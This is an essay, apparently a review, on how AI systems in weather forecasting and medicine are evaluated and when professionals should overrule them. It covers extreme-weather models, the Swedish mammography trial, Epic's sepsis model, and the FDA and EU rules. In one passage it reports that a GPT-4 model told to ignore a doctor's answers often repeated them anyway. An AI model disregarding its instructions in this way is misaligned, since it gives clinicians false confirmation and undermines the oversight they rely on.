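A weather model can have an excellent average record and still fail on the days that matter most, because record-breaking weather is too rare to affect the average much. Such weather is also a distribution shift for a learned model, since the training data contain nothing so extreme for that place and time of year.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for temperatures and wind speeds in 2018 and 2020 that went beyond anything in the 1979–2017 data for the same grid cell and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone. They then compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the European centre's high-resolution physics-based model.

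The learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on what the models can predict. Their counts overstate the number of separate events, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring grid cells, but they found the same pattern in both years and for heat, cold and wind.

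Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the test compared two different kinds of forecast. Developers train models like GraphCast to make the average squared error as small as possible. For an uncertain temperature $Y$ and a forecast $f$, that error is

$$E[(Y-f)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + (E[Y]-f)^2,$$

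which is smallest when $f$ equals the mean, $E[Y]$. Suppose there is a 90% chance of 34°C tomorrow and a 10% chance of a record 42°C. The best forecast by this measure is 34.8°C. A model that gives it has not necessarily underestimated the chance of a record, but its output contains no sign of the danger. HRES simulates a single possible future, so it will sometimes produce 42°C. If researchers examine only the days on which the record fell, HRES has an advantage.

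Zhang and his co-authors anticipated part of this objection. They ran a second test that selected cases by what each model predicted instead of what happened, and HRES still performed better. This test addresses the selection of cases, but not the difference between predicting a mean and simulating a single future.

Wessel and his co-authors avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, which give probabilities. They scored forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from two learned models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, and from the European centre's physics-based ensemble. They used the Brier score, the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of an event and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter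 than every run in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every physics-based run started only 12 hours earlier.

A statistical adjustment of the same family as MOS easily corrected part of the physics-based ensemble's error. After the adjustment, only 9–16% of records lay above all the ensemble's runs, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. Its Brier score for records improved by 14% but was still worse than those of both learned models.

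The result also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Most grid cells have no thermometer, so researchers compare forecasts with reconstructions of past weather, the same kind of data that learned models train on. One reconstruction contained 795,818 weather records set in 2022 and another contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When forecasts were checked against the second, the learned models lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead.

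The researchers also tested the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 was ahead again, by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. These smaller margins are probably the best guide, because neither learned model had trained directly on the station readings. About half of the record temperatures at the stations were still hotter than any forecast in the learned ensembles. The study covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues leave open whether learned models can predict hurricanes or rainfall beyond the historical range.

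*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) helps to reconcile the two studies. It retests GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, the three models that did worse than HRES on record-breaking events, after using a statistical method to turn each model's single-number forecasts into probabilities. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. Their output therefore contained useful information about extremes, but a forecaster who used their temperatures without correction would have underestimated a heatwave.

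Evidence on storms is also mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) covers 178 tropical cyclones and reports that two operational learned models improved on the physics-based ensemble by more near cyclones than over the whole globe. Melissa, which struck Jamaica in 2025, tied the record for the strongest winds at landfall in the Atlantic basin. According to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, the DeepMind model was the best individual model for Melissa's track, but the official forecasts of its strength beat all the guidance up to four days ahead. In a May 2026 talk, Zhang and colleagues noted that AI models predicted the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave. A forecast office therefore needs separate results for each hazard, and it will have only a few cases for the rarest ones.

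### Why doctors find out late or never

If a radiologist suspects cancer on a mammogram, the woman has further tests, and the radiologist usually learns the answer within weeks. A woman whose mammogram looks clear has no biopsy, so if she does have cancer, it may be discovered only when she finds a lump. Doctors call this an interval cancer because it appears between two screenings. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* puts interval cancers at around 30% of cancers in screened women. Even when one is found, it may be unclear whether anyone made a mistake, since the tumour may have grown after the mammogram or may not have been visible on it.

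A hospital that counts only confirmed cancers can badly overestimate a system's sensitivity, the share of cancers it detects. Suppose that 100 women in a screening programme have cancer and the system flags 80 of them. If only flagged women have biopsies, the hospital records 80 cancers and the system's sensitivity appears to be 100%. If 15 of the 20 missed cancers cause symptoms and are diagnosed over the next two years, the estimate falls to 80 out of 95, or 84%. The hospital would get the true figure of 80% only if it also found the last five cancers.

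Treatment can also hide a correct prediction. If antibiotics prevent the sepsis that a system warned of, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. A hurricane forecast can still be checked after an evacuation, because evacuating a coast doesn't change the storm's path. Screening finds some cancers that would never have harmed the patient, which doctors call overdiagnosis. Once a surgeon has removed a cancer found by screening, no one can tell whether that patient needed the operation.

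### The Swedish mammography trial

Researchers can avoid much of this by dividing patients at random into two groups and comparing what happens to each, which doesn't require knowing whether every answer was correct. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) did this with 105,934 women in Sweden's public screening programme and reported the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. This kind of trial provides the strongest evidence available for a clinical system because it measures what happens when radiologists use the software.

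In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, software gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The researchers followed the women for up to two years after screening to count the interval cancers.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
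|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper that also reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant.

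The 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that criterion. Although each group had about 53,000 women, the comparison depends on roughly 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other.

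The sensitivity figure also needs careful reading, because finding cancers that would never have caused harm raises it. The researchers calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers. With AI this is $6.4/(6.4+1.55)$, or 80.5%. The AI-supported group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening, but only 0.21 fewer interval cancers, so about six in seven of the extra cancers were not matched by a fall in interval cancers. Many of them would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. The position paper considers a genuine benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Data from the next screening round would help settle the question, since cancers found early in the first round should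 be missing from the second.

The trial also took a long time. The last women joined in December 2022, and the results on interval cancers were published in January 2026. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. That analysis could show that detection had not fallen, but it came too early to measure interval cancers, which take time to appear.

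The trial used version 1.7 of a product called Transpara, which has since been updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45%. The update looks like an improvement, but under the trial's rules the score also determines how many radiologists read a scan, so a clinic that installs version 2.1 is using a somewhat different procedure from the one the trial tested.

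### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, also supplied them with a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis. In Epic's own tests, the model had an AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, of between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

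A test of Epic's sepsis model covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the chosen alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis. So it missed two-thirds of the cases, and about seven alerts in eight were false. Epic replied that the test had left out the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model.

Distribution shift can produce a gap like this in more than one way, the simplest being a change in the mix of patients. In Michigan, where 7% of stays involved sepsis, about one alert in eight was correct. In a hospital where only 2% did, the same error rates would make about one alert in 26 correct. A hospital that knows its own sepsis rate can calculate this in advance. It can't do so if the model's inputs mean something different there, for instance because its doctors routinely order a blood test that doctors elsewhere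 order only when they are worried. To find that out, it has to test the model on its own patients.

Using Michigan records from 2018 to 2020, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues found evidence of a related weakness in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The Epic model scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before doctors had ordered a blood culture, it did about as well as chance. Much of its apparent success probably came from signs in the record that doctors already suspected an infection, so they would have learned little from its warnings.

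These results concern the original model, which Epic has since revised. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022), the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients before using it. That addresses one cause of the failure but leaves each hospital to check the result, and many have not done such checks. In the 2023 survey data used in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025), about 65% of hospitals had predictive models, and 61% of those had tested them for accuracy on their own data.

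### Language-model tools

Researchers can compare a sepsis score with a diagnosis, but a language model's advice is harder to check. When a doctor asks a model what might be wrong with a patient, a good reply may list several possibilities, recommend a test and mention a danger to rule out. Researchers can't tell from the patient's final diagnosis whether each part of the reply was good advice, so they usually ask doctors to grade the replies.

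OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) tests language models on 5,000 conversations, each with its own criteria written by doctors. A language model grades the replies against these criteria, which makes it easy to test every new version, and the test can catch dangerous omissions. But OpenAI also sells some of the models being tested, and the conversations involve no real patients, so the grades can't be checked against patient outcomes.

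A better test is to study the tool in use at a clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that reviewed their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who later graded a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the groups.

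The Nairobi result is encouraging, but OpenAI took part in the study, and the graders worked from written notes, so a tool that improved only the notes could seem to have improved the care. The model has also long been superseded, and a clinic that switches to a newer, more capable one still has no measurements of how well its own staff work with it. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit from clinical AI in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials and the task is to spot something in an image.

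Monitoring a language model after installation is difficult for the same reasons. A hospital can easily count how often doctors accept its suggestions, but a high rate may reflect either good suggestions or doctors who have stopped checking them. To tell which, the hospital could ask doctors who haven't seen the model's answers to review a random sample of cases, and follow some of those patients long enough to learn the diagnosis. It would have to repeat this after each update, which takes far more work than checking a weather forecast against what happened.

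### Feedback in the two fields

Neither field has a perfectly independent source of truth. Some of the hurricane center's forecasters also write its verification report, and the reconstructions used to test forecasts of record heat come partly from physics-based models. But the center's forecasts are public and fixed in advance, so outsiders can score them again. Franklin did this for 2026, and so did HurriLab, which supplied the Isaias comparison. HurriLab is not wholly disinterested either, since its founder, Wallace Hogsett, had led the hurricane center's adoption of AI models. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) makes outside checks easier by providing observations, a standard set of dangerous weather events and open code that anyone can run on a model. Outsiders can rarely do the same for a clinical system, because they would need patients' records and often the company's permission.

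| Feedback | Hurricane forecasts | Clinical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | First errors within days, final figures after the season | Weeks for a biopsy, two years or more for a missed cancer |
| Completeness | Every regular forecast counts while the storm lasts, but the most extreme storms are few | Good for patients who have further tests; missed and prevented illness often goes unrecorded |
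| Independence | The forecast cannot change the storm, and outsiders can rescore it; the center reconstructs the tracks itself | The system's output can affect both who gets tested and what happens to them; outsiders need access to records |

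## When should a professional overrule a system that is usually right?

A doctor can learn from a system's track record how often it is wrong, but not whether it is wrong in a particular case. Suppose a system that is right 95% of the time recommends a drug she would have withheld. She has to decide whether this is one of the times it is wrong, perhaps within minutes and with no way to examine how the system reached its answer.

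### An obligation to comply

Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025), in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, argue that she may have no real choice. Their argument concerns life-critical care in highly digitised workplaces, which they call artificial epistemic niches. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A clinician depends on a machine-learning system whose output she cannot critically assess on the spot.
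2. If she ignores the output and it was correct, her patient may suffer serious harm.
3. She could justify taking that risk only if she had reasons to think the output wrong, and she cannot obtain such reasons in the time available.
4. She therefore has a moral obligation to comply.

Pozzi and colleagues call this harmful epistemic dependence. Hardwig's layman could suspend judgement when the best experts disagreed, but a clinician with a sick patient has to act, and doing nothing also means ignoring the recommendation. Part of the harm is to her position as a professional, because she still made the decision even though she could not have defended a different one.

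Van den Hoven made a similar argument in the 1990s about people, such as air traffic controllers, who work with expert information systems. *How to be a responsible slave* (Rooksby, 2009) lists the four conditions under which van den Hoven thought it applied: users cannot follow everything the computers are doing, they have to decide quickly and without outside help, the software may contain errors, and as a result they cannot question it in the way people normally question an expert. He called such users "epistemically enslaved" and concluded that they are not morally responsible for disasters they cause by acting on the system's errors.

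Rooksby thinks this goes too far. By the same reasoning, she points out, she would be enslaved to her mechanic and her glasses. She also distinguishes between believing an output and choosing what to do about it. French police officers once shot dead the driver of a car that a computer had wrongly listed as stolen. They may have had no way of knowing the record was false, but they did not have to shoot. Similarly, a sepsis alert may oblige a doctor to take infection seriously while leaving her free to choose between antibiotics, a repeat blood test and an hour of close observation. She has fewer options to consider when a system recommends one drug at one dose.

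Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven's remedy is to design workplaces that give clinicians room to deliberate. A hospital could, for example, display the system's error rate for similar patients beside each recommendation, or run the system early enough for a doctor to repeat a test. Van den Hoven's earlier *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development* proposed a "meta-task responsibility", a duty of both users and IT professionals to make sure in advance that they will be able to carry out their other duties. Acting in advance makes sense because nobody can redesign a workplace during an emergency. But most of the duty would have to fall on the hospital and the manufacturer, since a doctor on a ward has little say in what software her hospital buys.

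### The broken leg

The third step of the argument is open to doubt, because a clinician who cannot assess how a system reached its output may still know something about the patient that suggests the output is wrong.

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula that uses a professor's age, academic field and temperament gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg, no sensible person would stick with the formula. Nobody needs to understand how the formula works to reject its prediction, because the broken leg is close to decisive and the formula doesn't account for it.

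Rooksby describes a controller who sees an aircraft heading for a runway that her information system lists as clear. Rooksby suggests that the controller might still accept the system's report over her own belief, because the system is generally more reliable than she is. That would usually be a mistake. The system's general reliability matters little once the controller can see the aircraft, and telling an incoming pilot to circle delays the landing by only a few minutes.

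Meehl did not mean the broken-leg example to justify overruling formulas in general. His book reviewed about twenty studies, and in nearly all of them simple statistical rules predicted at least as well as clinicians. A clinician who treats every doubt as a reason to overrule the formula will do so far too often.

Sometimes a system detects a decisive fact that its operators have missed. In 2015, a computerised safety system stopped the Smiler, a rollercoaster at the British theme park Alton Towers, because a stalled carriage was on the track. Staff who did not realise the carriage was there overruled the system, and the collision seriously injured five people. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) use this case in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* because they found little documentation of similar accidents with medical AI. They consider harm from overruling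 a correct system largely under-researched in medicine.

### How wrong overrides cancel right ones

Whether a reviewer improves on a system depends on how many of its errors she corrects and how many of its correct outputs she wrongly overrules. Suppose she reviews 1,000 cases from a system that is right 95% of the time. If she corrects 60% of its 50 errors, she gains 30 correct cases. But if she also wrongly overrules 30 of its 950 correct outputs, about 3.2%, she loses everything she gained.

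More generally, let $a$ be the system's accuracy, $c$ the share of its errors that she corrects, and $w$ the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrules. Her net gain per case is

$$c(1-a) - wa,$$

which is positive only if

$$w < \frac{c(1-a)}{a}.$$

The table shows the limit for a reviewer who always corrects 60% of errors.

| System's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors she corrects | Correct outputs | Share she can wrongly overrule before losing her gain |
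|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 900 | 6.7% |
| 95% | 50 | 30 | 950 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 990 | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.6 | 999 | 0.06% |

A reviewer who wrongly overrules 2% of correct outputs would therefore improve the 95% system by 11 cases per thousand but, with the same skill and habits, make the 99% system worse by about 14.

In a single case with only two possible answers, an override is more likely to be right than wrong only if the system is probably wrong, given everything the doctor can see. If the system is right 95% of the time, the odds are 19 to 1 in its favor before she looks at the patient. Whatever makes her doubt it must therefore be more than 19 times as common when the system is wrong as when it is right, or more than 99 times as common if the system is right 99% of the time. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but an impression that the patient looks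 fairly well rarely does.

Overriding also becomes harder as systems improve because reviewers get less practice at recognizing errors. A reviewer who checks 1,000 cases sees 50 errors from the 95% system but only ten from the 99% system. Developers may also remove the easiest errors first. If the remaining errors occur in cases that are also hard for people, the reviewer will probably correct fewer than 60% of them, and the limit in the last column will be even lower.

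These figures apply only if every error is equally bad, which is seldom true. Suppose the system classifies a scan as clear, and missing a cancer would do five times as much harm as an unnecessary further test. The doctor should order the test if the chance of cancer is above one in six. To reach that threshold, her reason for doubt needs to be only about four times as common among missed cancers as among scans that really are clear. Overruling a system to take a precaution that does little harm therefore requires much less evidence than overruling it to withhold a treatment.

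The figures also use the system's average accuracy. In a subgroup of patients for whom it is right only 70% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 60% of its errors could wrongly overrule a quarter of its correct outputs without reducing accuracy. A doctor who knows which patients the system handles poorly can focus her doubts on them.

### When forecasters depart from the guidance

Weather forecasters can measure what their changes achieve, and some have done so. In *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting*, Harold Brooks of the US National Severe Storms Laboratory worked out how often a forecaster could usefully improve on the temperatures from model output statistics (MOS). In the United States in 1993, one set of next-day MOS forecasts was within 5°F of the observed temperature 85% of the time and within 10°F over 98% of the time. Brooks argued that an error of 5°F or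 less hardly matters to anyone, except near freezing. A forecaster predicts a high and a low every day, or 730 temperatures a year. On these figures, she could usefully improve at most about one high and one low a week, and could make a big difference to perhaps 14 forecasts a year.

Brooks then compared two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A leaves MOS alone when it will be exactly right and otherwise moves the forecast one degree in the right direction. Forecaster B leaves MOS alone when it will be within 10°F and predicts the exact temperature on the few remaining days. By root-mean-square error, a standard measure of average error, A improves on MOS by 17.4% and B by 11.1%. An office that ranked its forecasters by average error would wrongly reward A, whose changes are too small to help the public, over B, who prevented all the worst mistakes.

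Brooks therefore suggested measuring how well forecasters recognise the days when they can improve the forecast, and how well they do on those days. But he pointed out that physics-based models do best when the atmosphere behaves simply, so MOS tends to fail on the days that are hardest to forecast, and the forecaster then has to rely on her own knowledge of the atmosphere. He also thought there was a significant probability that within 20 years people would do little more than present the forecasts. People still write the forecasts at the US National Hurricane Center, and their forecasts have beaten the models at predicting rapid intensification.

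The Canadian meteorologists Purcell and Carlsen tested whether a forecaster could beat an automatic product called SCRIBE. Their office on the prairies had fully automated its forecasts for three to five days ahead in 2001. Many of its meteorologists complained that they could do better, but for more than three years none accepted an invitation to prove it. In autumn 2004, Carlsen, who had the office's best verification scores that year, spent about ten weeks revising the forecasts for five cities. He compared SCRIBE with several weather models and outside forecasts, and usually changed its forecast only where it differed markedly from their average.

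The test also included a crude automatic rule, which the office nicknamed the "Very Idiotic but Potentially Embarrassing Routine". It made every "sunny" forecast cloudier and raised the daytime high if it was less than nine degrees above the overnight low.

| Part of the forecast | Carlsen's changes | Share that helped | Change in error, Carlsen | Change in error, automatic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
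| Cloud cover | 310 | 82% | −57% | −54% |
| Temperature | 102 | 71% | −6% | −18% |
| Precipitation | 75 | 36% | +7% | +1% |
| Wind | 8 | 38% | slightly worse | no changes |
| Overall | 495 | 72% | −4% | −9% |

Carlsen's changes helped nearly three times out of four, but they reduced the overall error by only 4%. Most of his successes were in cloud cover, which the public ranked as the least important part of the forecast in a 2002 survey. His changes to precipitation, which the public ranked first, usually made things worse. The rule, which contained no meteorology, reduced the overall error by more than twice as much as he did.

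Purcell and Carlsen tested one forecaster for one season, so another forecaster might have done better or worse. But the season favoured the one they tested, because SCRIBE was at its worst in autumn. Purcell and Carlsen concluded that his successful changes mostly corrected known biases and that a computer could easily make the same corrections. Similarly, a doctor who keeps overruling a system for the same reason should report it, so that the developers can correct the system for everyone. After that, her overrides are most useful when she knows a fact specific to the case.

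The US Weather Prediction Center, which issues national forecasts of rain and temperature, has a longer record. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak et al., 2014) covers about two decades of its work. For an inch or more of rain on the first day, forecasters did 20–40% better than the two main American models and 5–15% better than the European one. They also improved on MOS temperatures, generally by a large amount when they changed a temperature by at least 8°F. This fits Brooks's view that the rare, large corrections are the ones worth making.

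But the forecasters did not beat the best guidance available at about the same time, a statistically corrected combination of many model runs. The comparison with single models had overstated their contribution. The National Weather Service has since built this kind of guidance into its National Blend of Models, a common starting point for its local forecasts, so its forecasters now have a harder baseline to beat.

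### Doctors and AI on the same case

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from several fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The combination tended to beat the better of the two where people had been more accurate than the AI, and to fall short where the AI had been more accurate. This fits the override calculation, since the less accurate partner has to be very good at telling when the other is wrong. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most of the systems were much weaker than today's.

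McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, found the same order in medicine. They asked 20 clinicians to list possible diagnoses for difficult published cases. The correct diagnosis was among the first ten in 44% of the lists from clinicians using internet search, 52% from clinicians using a Google language model, and 59% from the model alone. The model helped the clinicians, but they would have done better by copying its list. In some cases they must have left out a correct diagnosis that the model could have given them.

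Better ways of having doctors and AI work together can narrow this gap. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to work alongside a doctor. Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, each worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's analysis first, while the other gave their own answers, then saw the AI's and could revise. The program also produced a summary of where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis.

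| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctors | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI-alone figure comes from only 30 answers, and the 90% in the trial's abstract matches their median. The difference between the AI alone and the doctors who used it was not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that the doctors made the AI's answers worse, and it gives no evidence that they improved them. In an earlier trial with the same cases, an ordinary version of the model did not significantly improve the doctors' performance, although it scored far higher on its own.

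Everett and colleagues examined how the AI's advice changed the answers of doctors who had first answered without it. The score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83, so the advice helped about four times as often as it did harm. However, the "conventional resources" score is from the same doctors' first attempt, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the case.

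The order also affected the AI. Its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it received her answers first, and in 3% when it worked first. The model had instructions to ignore her answers but did not always do so. A doctor who pastes in her own diagnosis and asks for a second opinion may therefore mistake a repetition of her answer for independent confirmation. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma also warn about cases in which doctor and system agree and are both wrong, which other researchers call "false confirmation". A hospital that wants a system to reveal a doctor's mistakes should have the system analyse the case before receiving her answer.

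Written cases also give doctors little chance to spot "broken legs", the decisive facts that a model lacks. The doctor and the model receive the same text, so she cannot notice that the patient is struggling to breathe or hear something he failed to tell the nurse. Everett and her co-authors point out that real doctors have to gather the information that their trial supplied. Trials of this kind therefore probably underestimate what a doctor can add at the bedside. They are better evidence about disagreements in which the doctor and the model have the same information, where the case for deferring to the model is strong.

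It has probably become stronger since Everett and her colleagues enrolled their doctors between December 2024 and January 2025, because models have improved greatly. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports on a Harvard-led study in which OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency-room triage, choosing tests and managing cases. As accuracy on such tasks rises, a doctor can reject a smaller share of correct answers before overruling the system does more harm than good.

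### Which disagreements favour the person

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma reject any standing rule for disagreements between a doctor and an AI system. They discuss a hypothetical 75-year-old man who arrives at hospital short of breath, with a small blood clot in the lung. He has chronic kidney disease and has had bleeding in the gut. An AI system that has performed about as well as human clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners. His doctor prefers to watch him closely and give no drug, because the patient seems stable and is worried about bleeding after earlier bad experiences. Medical guidelines do not establish which option is better.

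If the doctor always deferred to the system, she would ignore what the patient had told her, but if she always overruled it, there would be little point in having it. Kempt and Nagel instead propose that any disagreement over a diagnosis should go to another physician. In this case that could delay an urgent treatment, and the second physician might recommend a third option. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma argue that the doctor should first find out what the disagreement is about. Her recommendation and the system's may be based on different evidence, different weightings of the same evidence, or avoiding different harms. After reconsidering, she might choose a shorter course of the drug.

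However, a compromise is not necessarily safer than either original option. A short course could expose the patient to bleeding and still fail to treat the clot. Advice to "consider the context" is also not much help to a doctor with ten minutes to decide. But combining the distinction between kinds of disagreement with the override calculation can show when a person has a good case for overruling the system.

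A professional has the strongest case for overruling the system when she has a reliable fact that it did not receive and that would change the answer, such as an allergy missing from the record. Her case is also strong when she can see that the system has misread the facts. In Everett's trial, the model described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F as having a fever, which starts at 100.4°F. A doctor pointed this out and the model corrected the error. In both situations, the professional can check the facts without knowing how the system works.

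A professional also has good reason to doubt the system when a case falls outside the conditions in which the system was tested, but this alone does not make her own answer right. For example, a forecaster facing record-breaking heat should suspect that a machine-learning model's single temperature forecast is too low, but she still needs evidence to decide how much to raise it.

The system's accuracy does not settle a disagreement about what the patient wants. If the man with the clot understands the risks and fears another bleed more than the clot, his doctor can follow his wishes without claiming the system has miscalculated.

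A doctor's case for overruling the system is weakest when she has only the information it used and weighs that information differently. Experienced clinicians have knowledge they find hard to put into words, and Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma object to treating it as inferior by default. They also think claims that AI outperforms doctors are often inflated. But a hospital can test a doctor's hunches by recording each disagreement and its outcome, as the Canadian forecasters did. Until someone has done that, her confidence is weak evidence that the system has made one of its rare errors.

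### What the law presumes

American law generally assumes that doctors can check a recommendation if the software is designed properly. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so the FDA's device rules don't apply to it. The FDA explains the conditions in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). This replaced a 2022 version on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exclusion, so a polyp detector remains a device however clearly its output is explained.

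According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the makers of other software must also intend it to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. A clinician in a case of harmful epistemic dependence lacks this ability. Software that fails the condition is still legal, but it counts as a device, and the FDA can demand evidence from the manufacturer that it is safe and effective. This division of labour is reasonable because an outside body examines the systems whose answers the user cannot check.

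The agency also recognises that a doctor needs time for such a review. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance dropped most of the earlier language that automatically classed software for time-critical decisions as a device. The FDA will instead consider the urgency of the decision and the level of automation when it judges whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation. This resembles van den Hoven's condition about time pressure. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* notes that the agency will also choose not to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation. A doctor who sees only one option has nothing to compare it with, so she depends more on the explanation that comes with it.

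A language model's explanation may be poor evidence of how it reached its recommendation. A doctor with enough time can check the studies and patient facts it cites, but the recommendation may not have been based on them, so a fluent explanation could make her feel that she has reviewed the basis when she has not.

The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on the power to intervene. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI, to design them so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 August 2028 at the latest.

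Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma complain that rules of this kind allow people to overrule a system without specifying when they should. A statute probably could not specify that for every ward and disease. A hospital could do more by giving its doctors the system's error rates for different kinds of patients and recording how their overrides turn out.

Courts may affect doctors' choices more than either set of rules. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which a doctor received advice from an AI system and the patient was harmed. When the system had recommended standard care, people judged the doctor more favourably if he had followed the advice. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect him in a similar way. The experiment therefore did not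 support the idea that jurors would always punish doctors for following AI advice.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors sided with the patient more often if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the system had also missed it. For the brain bleed, nearly three in four sided with the patient when the AI had flagged it, compared with about half when the AI had missed it. Fewer sided with the patient if they learned how often the system raised false alarms. Real verdicts could differ, because participants in both studies read short summaries and did not hear from lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberate with other jurors.

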